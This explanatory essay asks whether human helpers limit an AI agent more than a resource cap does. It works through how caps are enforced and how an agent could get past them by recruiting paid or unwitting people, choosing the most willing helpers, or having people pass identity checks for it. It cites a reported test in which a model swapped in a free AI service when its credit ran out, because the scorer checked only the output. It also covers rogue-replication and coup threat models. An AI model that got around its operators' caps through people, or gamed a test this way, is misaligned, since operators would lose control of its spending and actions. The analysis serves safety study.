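# Do human intermediaries limit what an AI agent can acquire?

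## What a resource cap covers, and how people fall outside it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run code, search the web, send messages or buy things. Each step uses resources, and the people who run agents often set a resource cap in advance, which is a technical limit on the money, computing power, access or other means an agent may use. The cap applies to the agent's own accounts. It does not apply to a person the agent asks for help, who can pay a bill, sign a contract or open an account on the agent's behalf.

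A human channel is any route by which an agent gains resources outside its cap through a person's actions, and a helper is a person who acts for the agent in this way. According to the friction argument, human channels are slow, costly, legally bound and visible, and so limit an AI more than a cap alone would. According to the leakage objection, they let an agent past its cap faster than these constraints can hold it back. Understanding either view requires a fairly exact idea of what a cap does.

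### What a cap limits, and how software enforces it

Operators can cap many things at once. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes separate budgets for tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers charge), calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and dollars. Its sample budgets are small, at 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds and 5 dollars. The run ends when the agent exhausts any one budget. The scheme also lists the tools an agent may use, so an agent engaged to analyse data cannot call a payment service even if it could technically reach one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath an agent, distinguishes such permissions from budgets, which limit how much allowed work may run but never authorize the work itself. An agent with 1,000 dollars and no permission to open accounts cannot use the money to open one on its own.

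Many of these caps are meant to prevent runaway bills. Ye and Tan open with a research system from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other questions for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. Khan (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns in *Token Budgets*, but warns that the collection does not measure how common they are. A limit that reliably stops such a loop may still do nothing to stop an agent from emailing a person to ask for resources.

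*Claude apps gateway spend limits*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how a spending cap is enforced. The gateway is a relay that a company installs between its developers and the model provider. When a developer sends a request, the gateway looks up that developer's caps and spending so far in the day, week or month. If the spending exceeds any cap, the gateway refuses the request and returns the time at which the cap resets. Otherwise it forwards the request. Once the response comes back, a meter calculates the cost from the token counts and adds it to the running totals.

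Because usage is counted only after each request, one large request can push the total over the cap. In an experiment by Ye and Tan, a monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after the agent had used 56,000. *Agent libOS* reduces this overshoot by reserving, before each call, the maximum that the call is configured to use. Another design, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), prevents an agent from getting a second budget by being restarted, renamed or given a new identity. Anthropic has the gateway let requests through by default when it cannot reach its spending database, so that a database fault does not stop everyone's work. An administrator can reverse this setting.

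This bookkeeping covers only what passes through the metered system, which is often smaller than one would expect. A spending cap described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* applies to one service in one project. When it takes effect, other services and projects keep running, and persistent resources such as computing and storage continue to incur charges. Khan points out that even a perfect counter limits only the spending that the provider reports. Payment firms can apply the same principle to shop purchases. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the agent buys with a single-use payment token that has a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry date. The token tightly limits charges to the buyer's card, but not to anyone else's.

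### One request to one person

Suppose a small museum runs an agent that transcribes old ships' logs, with a budget of 1,000 dollars. After three weeks the agent has spent 940 dollars, and a third of the logs remain. It asks a volunteer who has helped with the project before to rent a server in her own name for 200 dollars a month. She does so and sends the agent the login. The cap has worked as designed, and the museum's ledger still shows 940 dollars spent, but the agent has had the use of 1,140 dollars' worth of resources.

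If the agent had instead spent only 700 dollars when it wrote to her, and had repaid her the 200 from its budget, the ledger would show 900 dollars and the limit on money would have held. But if the museum had also barred the agent from running its own servers, the agent would have got around that restriction. Paid help gets around a limit on money only when the helper gives more than she receives, but it can get around a limit on access however much she is paid.

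Let *B* be the cap, *m* the spending that the meter counts, and *h* the value of what helpers supply minus what the agent pays them from its budget. The agent commands resources worth *m* + *h*, but the cap guarantees only that *m* ≤ *B*. The quantity *h* can be negative, since a helper may take the money and supply nothing. It is also hard to state in dollars when the helper supplies a signature or a name.

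If the museum's director raises the budget to 1,500 dollars, *B* has changed and no human channel exists, because the agent got more from the people entitled to decide. But a junior employee who lifts the cap without authority, at the agent's request, is a helper.

### What helpers supply, and what they know

The volunteer supplied three things at once: her money, her name on the account, and her standing as someone the hosting company can hold to a contract. They are worth considering separately because an AI agent faces different obstacles to obtaining each.

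| What the person supplies | How it might look in the museum's project | What the museum's meter records |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The volunteer pays the server's rent | Nothing |
| Labour | A student types out pages that the software cannot read | Any fee the agent pays |
| Identity | The volunteer opens the hosting account and proves who she is | Nothing |
| Legal standing | She accepts the host's contract and answers for it | Nothing |
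| Physical presence | Someone carries a disk of scans from an archive to the office | Any fee the agent pays |
| Access | A librarian lends a login to her university's computers | Nothing |

Helpers can also be witting or unwitting, depending on whether they know what the task is for. The volunteer is witting if she understands that the server will take the agent over its budget. She is unwitting if she believes that the museum's staff sent the message. Knowing that software wrote it does not make her witting if she believes the server fits within the budget. Payment does not determine whether a helper is witting either, since an agent may hire an unwitting helper through an online marketplace or persuade a witting one to work for nothing.

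### Friction and checkpoints

Friction is delay, cost or failure that a human channel adds without anyone deciding to stop the agent. For example, the volunteer reads the message the next morning, mistypes her card number, gives up until the weekend and then rents a server of the wrong size. Nobody has objected, but the agent has lost four days.

A checkpoint is a point where a person or firm can examine a request and refuse it. Company software has many of them. For example, Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* lets an administrator review requests from staff who want a higher limit. A hosting company has a checkpoint if it asks new customers for identity papers and turns some of them away. An agent with patience or money can wait out friction, and one with enough helpers can spread the friction across them, but a checkpoint works as long as someone reviews requests properly and refuses them.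 A checkpoint becomes friction if nobody reviews the request and it goes through automatically after a day.

A human intermediary can also get an AI past an identity check, which firms call "know your customer" or KYC. *RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models of an earlier generation on the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. One task was to pass a simple identity check with a made-up identity card and a matching selfie. Every model failed it, and AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to ordinary finance "without human enablers". The same models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI expected scores on the identity task to rise with better image generation, so the failure is now out of date, but the qualification about human enablers still holds. A volunteer with a real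 passport will pass a check that only confirms that the customer is who she claims to be.

### Three kinds of limit

A hard upper bound is an amount the agent cannot exceed however long it tries. A limit on speed restricts how much the agent can gain in a given time, but not in total. A chance of being stopped limits neither the pace nor the total, but makes each attempt risky.

Commercial software offers the first two together. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps spending by an organization on the "Build" tier at 1,000 dollars per calendar month, and separately limits how many requests and tokens it may send each minute. The monthly cap resets, so it allows 12,000 dollars over a year. It therefore sets a hard bound on total spending for a task that lasts a week, but limits only the rate of spending for an agent that runs indefinitely.

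A closed cap, meaning one with no route around it, sets a hard upper bound on whatever it meters, apart from the overshoots described above. People can provide the other two kinds of limit, a limit on speed and a chance of being stopped. The volunteer slows the agent down by taking a week, and she might ring the director, which could lead to the agent being stopped. She sets no hard bound, because although her savings are finite, no setting limits how many volunteers the agent may write to. Ten volunteers who each take a week can also work at the same time.

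How much protection a chance of being stopped provides depends on whether the agent is shut down or only refused one request. If every request carries an independent 10 per cent chance of shutdown, the agent gets through ten requests with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, and through twenty with probability about 12 per cent. If a refusal ends only that request and the agent may ask someone else, even a 90 per cent refusal rate means an average of ten attempts for each success, which slows the agent but doesn't stop it. The independence assumption favours the agent in at least one way, because a person who has heard about the first odd request may look harder at the second.

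### What exactly is being compared

The claim that people limit an AI "more than a cap" is ambiguous until one says which cap. Let *d* be what an agent gains by direct digital ways round its cap, with no person acting for it. What it commands is then *m* + *h* + *d*, and three situations are worth keeping apart:

- **A cap with no route around it.** Both *h* and *d* are zero. The museum's agent stops at 1,000 dollars, finished or not.
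- **A cap whose only way round is through people.** Here *d* is zero and everything turns on *h*. The agent can write to the volunteer, and to others like her.
- **A cap with direct digital ways round.** The agent can still write to the volunteer, but it can also sign itself up for free computing time or use an account that nobody has locked.

Access to people cannot make the second situation more restrictive than the first. An agent that can write to the volunteer can also leave her alone and work within its 1,000 dollars, so it keeps every option it had under the closed cap. It may choose badly and lose money to a dishonest helper, but that is not a reliable limit. If the friction argument is that human channels hold an agent below what a closed cap allows, it is wrong.

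The argument is much more plausible as a comparison between the second situation and the third. Caps in actual use have gaps, so the claim becomes that an agent that can acquire resources only through people will gain far less than one that can exploit a digital gap. The leakage objection is that this difference is small or shrinking. The two sides disagree about how large *h* is and how fast it grows.

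People can tighten a closed cap when spending within it requires their approval. For example, the museum could require the director to approve each purchase within the 1,000 dollars, and she could refuse spending that the software would have allowed. That is a good reason to require her approval, but it doesn't apply to the volunteer, who is entirely outside the metered route.

### Why a cap can push an agent outward

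A resource cap blocks one way of doing a task, but the agent still has the task to complete. In May 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of what AI agents could get away with inside four AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a small case from it. A test instructed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to log in to a given account and use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to solve a problem. The account had run out of credit. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but it also noted that the scorer checked only the output. So it searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

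In the out-of-credit case, the agent could find a free model with a web search and didn't need to ask anyone for anything. Whoever offered the model had presumably made it available to everyone and did nothing for this agent in particular, so the case belongs to the third situation, where there is a direct digital way around the cap. This is one incident on one test, so it doesn't show how often agents behave like this. But the conditions were ordinary, since 80,000 Hours adds that models usually work under compute limits, in tests and in real use, and have to finish before the credit runs out. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds a similar pattern in agents that cheat on tests. When one route closes, they often try another. His examples concern stolen answers more than extra resources, so they support the point only by analogy.

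## The case that people limit an AI more than a cap does

Suppose the museum finds every digital gap in its agent's cap and closes it. The agent still has a third of the logs to transcribe and 60 dollars to do it with, and the only way left to get more is to write to somebody. The friction argument is a prediction about what happens next, and it rests on four premises about people:

1. People act at human speed.
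2. People want payment or a reason.
3. People answer to the law.
4. People notice, remember and talk.

On this view, an agent that has to go through people will gain little, gain it slowly, and run a growing risk that somebody stops it. The writers discussed below each defend part of this view, though none had resource caps in mind. They were responding to AI catastrophe scenarios in which a very capable system gets whatever it wants from the people around it because it is cleverer than they are. Their points also apply to the museum's agent, some better than others.

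### People act at human speed

An agent can write a thousand messages in the time the volunteer takes to read one, but it cannot make her read faster. Some jobs also need one person to finish before another can start. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even with John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quickness, working on it. Grace infers that an AI somewhat more intelligent than any person might do a large part of one such project, but would not do the work of a whole society.

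This premise limits how fast an agent gains resources, but not the total it can gain. If a favour is worth *v* dollars and takes *L* days, and *k* helpers work at once, the agent gains *kv*/*L* dollars a day. One volunteer who takes a week to supply 200 dollars' worth of server time adds about 29 dollars a day, and fifty add about 1,430 dollars a day. So human speed holds an agent back only if the agent has a deadline or if *k* has to stay small, either because the steps must follow one another or because few people have what the agent needs. A month's delay could make an agent miss a deadline, but it would matter little to one that runs until somebody turns it off.

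The best-known general case that AI will transform the economy slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. In their account, a new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change around it, with a speed limit at each stage. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

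But this argument is about adoption. Replacing an air traffic control system requires many people to agree, along with new training and new rules, whereas a volunteer can rent a server in ten minutes once she sits down to do it. The slowness of institutions is good evidence about an agent that needs an institution to change, but it is weak evidence when the agent just needs one person to do something people already do every day.

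Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general claim in the follow-up essay that bears directly on human channels. They hold that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, had disputed this in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any list of things it cannot do will be irrelevant. The two camps later wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which opens with the disagreement unresolved.

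For human channels, each side seems right about a different quantity. However well an agent is designed, it must wait overnight for the volunteer to open her email, so *L* has an external floor. But the number of people who say yes depends partly on how well the agent chooses them and what it writes. A more capable agent may also need fewer people, because it can do more of the work itself.

### People want payment or a reason

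If helpers always charged what their help was worth, the friction argument would give something close to a hard upper bound on money. The net value of their help, *h*, would be zero however many helpers there were, so the agent would stay within its cap, *B*. With 60 dollars left, the museum's agent could buy 60 dollars' worth of typing and nothing more.

This bound holds only if the agent cannot receive gifts, get credit, or earn money that somebody else holds for it. Grace gives reasons to think that such earnings might be scarce. She argues that most of what a person can do comes from having a place in society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI's power would likewise depend on what society lets it do. She describes a possible future in which AI systems do impressive work but their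 owners get the proceeds, and the systems own no property, receive no pay and are generally distrusted. Intelligence might not make up for their lack of money, allies and evident trustworthiness. As evidence, she offers a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

The wage figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares people, who each have one working day and one reputation, while an agent can hold hundreds of conversations at once. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her scenario also depends on choices people can make differently. An AI with its own means of payment was mostly hypothetical when she wrote, but specifications such as OpenAI's single-use payment token now provide for one, within limits a person sets.

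The larger difficulty is with the words "or a reason", because an agent can give people a reason to help without spending any of its budget. The volunteer who paid for the server did so because they wanted the ships' logs transcribed. Grace acknowledges this difficulty. In her scenario, the AI systems are very persuasive, nobody can stop them from communicating, and there is "a constant risk of people willingly handing them power".

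Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They predicted in April 2025, and again in the follow-up essay, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Even if they are right, their prediction is not enough to support the friction argument. People who lend a login to a project they admire may not be acting against their own interest, or may not see that they are. The agent also wouldn't have to outperform trained humans, because trained humans can already talk people into a lot of things.

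People who agree to help may still help badly. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus's summer 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, is mostly about this. Elkus takes the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution, including deliberate resistance. The word has a narrower meaning here, which excludes decisions to stop the agent. Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin prepared it almost alone and needed others to tell him who would fight and who would collaborate. Informants, spies and senior officers each had a motive to pass good news upward, and Putin could not tell that it was false.

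Elkus argues that an AI without a body would also depend on people whose interests differ from its own. He complains that writers who imagine an AI takeover let human selfishness and folly help the machine but never hinder it. He suggests a comedy in which an AI sets out to cheat people and hucksters cheat it. There are real precedents, such as the Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trigger price surges in the software that managed them. People would also have their own machines to help them deceive the AI.

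Elkus's cases show that an agent can pay and get nothing, which would make *h* negative. How often that happens depends on whether the agent can check what it has bought. Putin could not verify the reports he received, but an agent can test a server login in a second. Scans of ships' logs fall in between. So unreliable help is a serious obstacle for an agent that needs people's judgement, local knowledge or loyalty, but a small one for an agent that needs computing power. Elkus does not think that human unruliness decisively refutes the catastrophe scenarios.

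### People answer to the law

The third premise mainly affects the kind of resource an agent can obtain. The law places few requirements on who types out a page of handwriting, but it requires a person or company that can be held responsible for opening a bank account or buying certain chemicals. Grace notes that AI systems without the legal rights of humans would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. The museum's agent can therefore get labour and ordinary computing fairly easily, but anything tied to a legal identity is harder to obtain.

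A helper such as the volunteer already has that identity, so the law can hold the agent back only by deterring her. For that, her act must be unlawful or at least expose her to a loss, and she must know this and think the consequences likely. The first condition probably fails in the museum's case, because it is normally legal to rent a server for a project you like, even if the project's software suggested it.

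The premise is much stronger where the help is plainly criminal. A person asked to carry forged papers into a bank risks prison, and she probably understands that even if she knows nothing about AI. An agent limited by law alone could therefore still get cheap, legal help, but would mostly be unable to get dangerous help. Whether that limit is enough depends on which kind of help the agent needs.

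### People notice, remember and talk

A spending cap tracks only dollars, while a volunteer remembers the whole request. She may wonder why a museum asked her to pay its hosting bill, recall it when a second message arrives, and mention it to another volunteer who received one too. Because volunteers can remember and compare requests, an agent's tenth may be harder to get granted than its first.

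An AI that relies on people risks being stopped, and public knowledge can raise that risk before any helper has noticed anything. In Grace's scenario, the main obstacle for the AI systems is that nearly everyone already understands what they are after, so people are suspicious of even a moving appeal. She also argues that an employer who cannot tell what an AI system values has a reason to hire someone else, even if the system would have done the job well.

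The premise holds only if the helper has something to notice, she cares enough to report it, and somebody can act on her report in time. An unwitting helper sees an ordinary favour, so she has nothing to report beyond a slightly odd email.

### Why people can catch what a cap misses

Another argument is that people can limit an agent in ways a cap cannot. A cap is one mechanism, and when it fails there may be no other safeguard. Anthropic's gateway, described above, lets requests through by default when it loses contact with its spending database. A cap also covers only what its designers thought of.

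The museum's agent might offer a small hosting firm the email addresses of the museum's visitors in exchange for six months of free service. The agent would stay within every budget it was given, because it would spend no money and none of the budgets count email addresses. But an employee of the hosting firm who read the offer might well find it strange and ask whether the museum's director knew. She could do this without a designer having written a rule about visitor lists in advance, because she has a general sense of what museums do and what people are entitled to trade.

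People may also fail independently of one another. If three people check a request, each misses a bad one 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). Three copies of the same filter catch no more than one copy does, because an input that gets past the first will get past the others.

That condition is hard to meet. One well-made message can mislead three people for the same reason, particularly if they work in the same office and each assumes the others have checked it. The agent also chooses whom to write to. And the calculation assumes that all three must approve the same request. If the agent needs only one of them to agree, independence helps it, because three people who judge differently give it three chances of a yes.

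### When everyone must agree, and when anyone will do

Large seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and his allies took Berlin with a few thousand troops and declared a new German government. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and workers across the country went on strike. Kapp had soldiers but could not run the state without civil servants, and he gave up after about four days.

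Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, treat this dependence as one of the main protections against a coup, but argue that AI could remove it. A leader who now needs soldiers and officials could replace them with AI systems that obey him, and would then no longer need to persuade anyone. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, introduces their subject as people who use AI to take power. The museum's agent is the reverse case, an AI that uses people. A commenter on their post on the forum LessWrong connects the two cases, pointing out that such a coup leader would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control it, which would make it easy for the AI to take power for itself.

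The historical argument for friction is strongest where a plan fails if any participant refuses. Suppose a plan needs fifty particular people, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all fifty agree is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. Real coups can survive some refusals, so this calculation overstates the difficulty, but it shows why needing many cooperators is a powerful check.

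Now suppose that an agent needs one person to rent it a server and can write to a hundred strangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The agent almost certainly gets its server, even though these people are far less willing to help than the fifty.

Several of the examples in this debate are cases where many people must cooperate. Elkus argues that American public health agencies, with all their expertise, could not get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that a hostile AI would have a far harder task. But the agencies needed most of the country to comply, while an agent looking for a login can ignore everyone who refuses, provided that none of them raises the alarm. The mask campaign is a fair comparison for an AI that wanted to govern a country or build a chip factory, because it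 would need a great many people to keep cooperating for years.

Davidson and his co-authors' warning about replacement also applies on a small scale. In the past, an agent setting up a trading company would have needed a bookkeeper, a lawyer's clerk and somebody to answer the letters, any of whom might have asked what the company was for. If the agent can do all that work itself, it needs only one person to sign. The check weakens as fewer people are needed, even though each person is as free to refuse as before.

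### From "slower and riskier" to "bounded"

The four premises support the claim that an agent working through people will gain resources more slowly, and at more risk, than one that can take them directly. They do not show a limit on how much the agent can gain. The speed at which people work does not limit how many of them can help, and the need to pay them does so only if nobody ever helps for free. The law blocks access to some kinds of resources but not others, and people's watchfulness makes each attempt risky.

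A defender could reply that a constant risk of shutdown limits an agent nearly as well as a cap, and this reply has some merit. Suppose each favour is worth 200 dollars, and each request carries a 10 per cent chance that somebody shuts the agent down before it gets anything. If all other requests succeed, the agent collects nine favours on average, worth 1,800 dollars. A lucky agent could collect many more, so this is not a maximum, but a museum might be able to accept that risk.

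The reply depends on the risk being 10 per cent each time. At 1 per cent, the average is 99 favours and 19,800 dollars, and the fourth premise implies only that the risk is above zero. The reply also assumes that the favours stay the same size. If one favour helps the agent get a bigger one, as a good server might help it find richer helpers, the expected total can grow without limit in theory. With a 10 per cent risk each time, this happens if each favour is 12 per cent larger than the last. In practice, the total would be limited by how much people have to give.

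Companies provide a rough test of the same inference. Grace asks why the usual argument for AI catastrophe would not also prove that corporations will destroy the world, since they too pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. She says one possible answer is that they consist of humans and so can be "somewhat reined in". All four premises are true of a company's staff, who work at human speed, expect wages, can go to prison and talk to journalists. Yet companies have grown to employ hundreds of thousands of people and control enormous wealth. An agent would find the same growth much harder because it would have to borrow the bank accounts, income and legal standing that companies already have. But companies still show that something dependent on people can acquire a great deal.

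Elkus compares an AI that has to deal with people to the AI mastermind of catastrophe stories, which meets no friction. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between an AI's capability and its power, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights in his summary of their essay. They deny that great capability would automatically bring control of the world, and they expect control to remain mainly with people and organizations. Both arguments use an AI that turns intelligence directly into resources as the alternative, and neither compares human channels with a cap that works.

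The friction argument fails against such a cap, as explained earlier, but it is a serious argument against a cap with gaps. Suppose the agent could sign itself up for 5,000 dollars' worth of free computing in an afternoon. If the museum closes that gap, and the agent can then get only 200 dollars' worth from a volunteer after a week of waiting, the agent is worse off, mostly because the museum closed the gap. The friction argument explains only why the remaining route through volunteers may be worth little to the agent, and only if helpers are as slow, scarce and wary as the premises require.

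## The case that people are a way around the cap

People who raise the leakage objection can accept nearly all of the friction argument about ordinary people. Even if most of the museum's volunteers are slow, want a reason to help, and might mention an odd email to somebody, the agent may still get past its cap. The selection argument is that the agent can choose whom to deal with. The addition argument is that a helper can supply things the cap was meant to withhold. The worst-case argument is that a limit on an agent with unknown goals should not depend on how people usually behave. Each argument can stand if the others fail, and defenders of friction have a different reply to each.

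### Selection: the agent needs only the most willing person

Suppose the museum has 400 past volunteers, who on average would want 500 dollars to rent a server in their own names for the museum's software. The director can learn very little from that average about what help will cost the agent, because the cost depends on how low the lowest prices go and how many people the agent can reach. If every volunteer wants exactly 500 dollars, an agent with 60 dollars left gets no help. If their prices are spread evenly between zero and 1,000 dollars, the average is still 500, but the lowest price among *n* people picked at random averages 1,000/(*n* + 1) dollars, or 100 dollars for nine people, 10 dollars for 99, and about 2.50 for all 400.

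The agent can also choose whom to ask, starting with the volunteers who answered quickly last time or who have written fondly about the ships' logs. This would work even if no message changed anyone's mind, since the agent would only be looking for people who were already willing. Experiments on persuasion address the separate question of whether it can persuade reluctant people.

Defenders of friction can reply that an agent looking for a volunteer who will agree may first reach a wary one who rings the museum's director, and one such call is enough to stop it. Suppose each person the agent writes to agrees with probability *q*, raises an alarm that stops the agent with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores the message. If the agent works through a long list one person at a time, its chance of getting a yes before it is stopped is *q*/(*q* + *r*). With *q* at 5 per cent and *r* at 1 per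 cent, that chance is about 83 per cent. If only one person in a thousand would agree and *r* stays the same, it falls to about 9 per cent, and a longer list doesn't improve it.

So selection works well for favours that many people would grant and few would report, such as renting a server, but badly for rare and alarming ones. It also becomes less effective as the agent needs more favours. At the same rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent, an agent that needs ten separate favours gets all ten before an alarm only about 16 per cent of the time. These odds depend heavily on *r*, which counts only the cases where someone's suspicion leads to a shutdown, and so may be far smaller than the share of people who find the message strange.

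An agent that selects willing people may also be selecting dishonest ones. The stranger who most readily agrees to open an account for a piece of software may be planning to keep the money. If one person in twenty agrees and only one in five of those delivers, the effective *q* falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the agent's chance of getting a working server before an alarm is raised drops to one half. This is a better reply than pointing to average reluctance, because it concerns the people the agent would end up with.

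### Addition: a helper supplies what the cap left out

For some resources, what matters is whether the agent has any at all, and arguments about price and delay miss this because they treat resources as amounts. The museum gave its agent no legal identity, so the agent goes from having none to having some as soon as a single volunteer opens an account for it. Her slowness also matters less than it seems, because if she takes a week to open an account that then works for a year, the agent loses one week and afterwards uses the account at its own speed, day and night.

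*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of research on agents up to the end of August, makes a similar point about hired people. It divides a working agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of software around it, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the work. Spending limits and credentials belong to the harness. The museum is the delegator. The volunteer is best counted as part of the environment, along with the websites the agent visits, and no setting in the harness controls what she will do.

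That is why, in their view, paid human action can get past the technical boundary of an agent's runtime, the software that runs it. An agent can buy physical presence, access that depends on somebody's identity, or social influence. Their example is RentAHuman, a marketplace that lets software search for people, post a task, accept an applicant, inspect proof of the work and release payment. They cite a February 2026 preprint on 303 tasks posted there, 99 of which were traced to software connections. The tasks included requests for impersonation and for help getting past login checks.

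This evidence shows that the route exists and that somebody has tried to use it for things a cap would exclude. It does not show how often such requests succeed, because a posted task may go unfilled. A software connection also does not prove that an agent chose the task, since a person can post a job through one. Zhu and Cai stress that their preprint covers one site at one moment.

Zhu and Cai recommend judging human involvement as a control channel with its own ways of failing. This applies to the people who are supposed to restrain an agent as well as to those who might help it. Approval requests can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and people who see many of them may start approving by habit. Requiring approval for every action would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Hiring people also raises questions about who screens out prohibited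 tasks, whether the proof of work is genuine, and who authorized the spending. Zhu and Cai still want human judgement where it can change a decision, alongside automated checks where software is faster and more reliable.

The friction argument assumes that people are slow and vigilant, and that assumption therefore needs testing in each setting. A director who approves two purchases a week may review each one carefully, but one who approves forty a day probably doesn't.

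The friction side answers the addition argument well by pointing out that borrowed resources remain tied to their owner. The volunteer can change the password or cancel her card, and the hosting company can call her. An agent that uses her account depends on her continuing goodwill, and anyone investigating the account will find her name on it. Relatedly, Zhu and Cai recommend ways to renew and revoke any permission that outlasts the original task.

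The museum can also restrict its agent to connecting only to machines on an approved list, which makes a login to the volunteer's server useless. But the volunteer could process the scans on her own server and email back the text, and the museum can hardly stop its agent from reading email if the project depends on volunteers. Nobody can revoke a finished transcription either. The reply is therefore strong for bank accounts and logins, which the agent must keep using, but much weaker for work that a helper completes and hands over.

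### Can anyone stop an AI from paying for computing power?

The same issue arises for AI systems that run without any owner. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned about AI that could copy itself from computer to computer, pay its own way and adapt to attempts to remove it. He argued that much of the question is whether such an AI can reliably earn what its hardware costs to rent, for example a dollar an hour for a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models. If it can, each copy can support itself, and any surplus can pay for more copies. He expected the number of copies to level off, but thought the AI might by then be very hard to shut down.

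Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought such systems would have to live at the edges of society with far less computing power than the leading companies, fighting off constant attempts to find them. He conceded that it would be hard to stop them from earning money through crime, but expected it to be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. He also argued that the more work they did, the easier they would be to detect.

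Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that legitimate computing would be easy to lock down. Locking it down would mean controlling who could buy or rent ordinary servers with eight high-end chips. He guessed that a large model might take up 5 terabytes and need eight to twelve such servers. Hjalmar Wijk took a similar view, pointing out that many such chips were untracked and that he could rent them from many places with very little identity checking. An AI could also recruit people to buy hardware or to act as the face of a company. Another commenter reported renting three eight-chip servers the week before with no identity check, though three would be too few for the model Greenblatt had in mind.

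Wijk's point about recruits is a practical example of the addition argument. If an identity check would stop an AI from buying machines, a person who can pass the check can buy them for it. Tighter checks would therefore help only if sellers also asked what customers wanted the machines for, or noticed when many customers were buying for the same user.

Ngo and Wijk disagreed less than their opening positions suggest, because they had different amounts of computing in mind. Wijk claimed that roughly human-level rogue systems might be hard to eliminate completely. He did not claim that they could get even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs, and he thought governments and companies could shut them out of most of the supply over time. Ngo was thinking more of systems that spend millions of dollars on computing, which he expected to attract the kind of attention that large criminal organizations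 do.

Both could be right. Buying enough computing to rival a major company would be hard to hide, even through many helpers, while renting one more server is almost impossible to notice. If so, friction restricts large operations but does little to protect a small cap. Wijk's argument is strongest for small sums like the museum's 1,000 dollars. However, none of the commenters measured any of this, and they were describing the chip market in mid-2024.

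### Worst case: a limit should not depend on typical behaviour

A resource cap is useful partly because it does not depend on the agent's goals. Let *s* be the agent's strategy, including whom it writes to, what it offers and how often it asks again. An ideal cap keeps metered spending *m*(*s*) at or below *B* for every *s*. Evidence about how people usually behave shows only how large *h*(*s*), the net value of their help, has been for strategies already tried. If the museum cannot vouch for its agent's goals, it needs to know the largest *h*(*s*) among all the strategies the agent could carry out, which can be large even when the average is small.

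Imagine that last spring the museum itself sent all 400 volunteers a single identical email asking them to sponsor a server, and four agreed. The agent might do better than that 1 per cent. If it were set on getting as much as possible, it could approach the likeliest volunteers first, give each a different reason and follow up with anyone who hesitated.

METR's work shows how a reassuring judgement can rest on the abilities of current systems. METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. In a later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, out by November 2025, METR defined rogue replication as the ability to acquire and maintain the resources an AI needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down. METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would gain this ability within six months if progress stayed on trend.

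METR based its reasoning on both the agents' limits and the obstacles they would face in the world. It made a deliberately aggressive projection that by April 2026 OpenAI's agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 13 hours and 25 minutes. Agents also did worse in ordinary life than on tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. To replicate, an agent would have to reliably run far more complex operations while fraud teams and law enforcement tried to catch it.

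METR's point about fraud teams and law enforcement is a reasonable form of the friction argument, but METR did not present it as a limit on every possible agent. METR assumed no sudden jump in progress, and the six months its judgement covered have passed.

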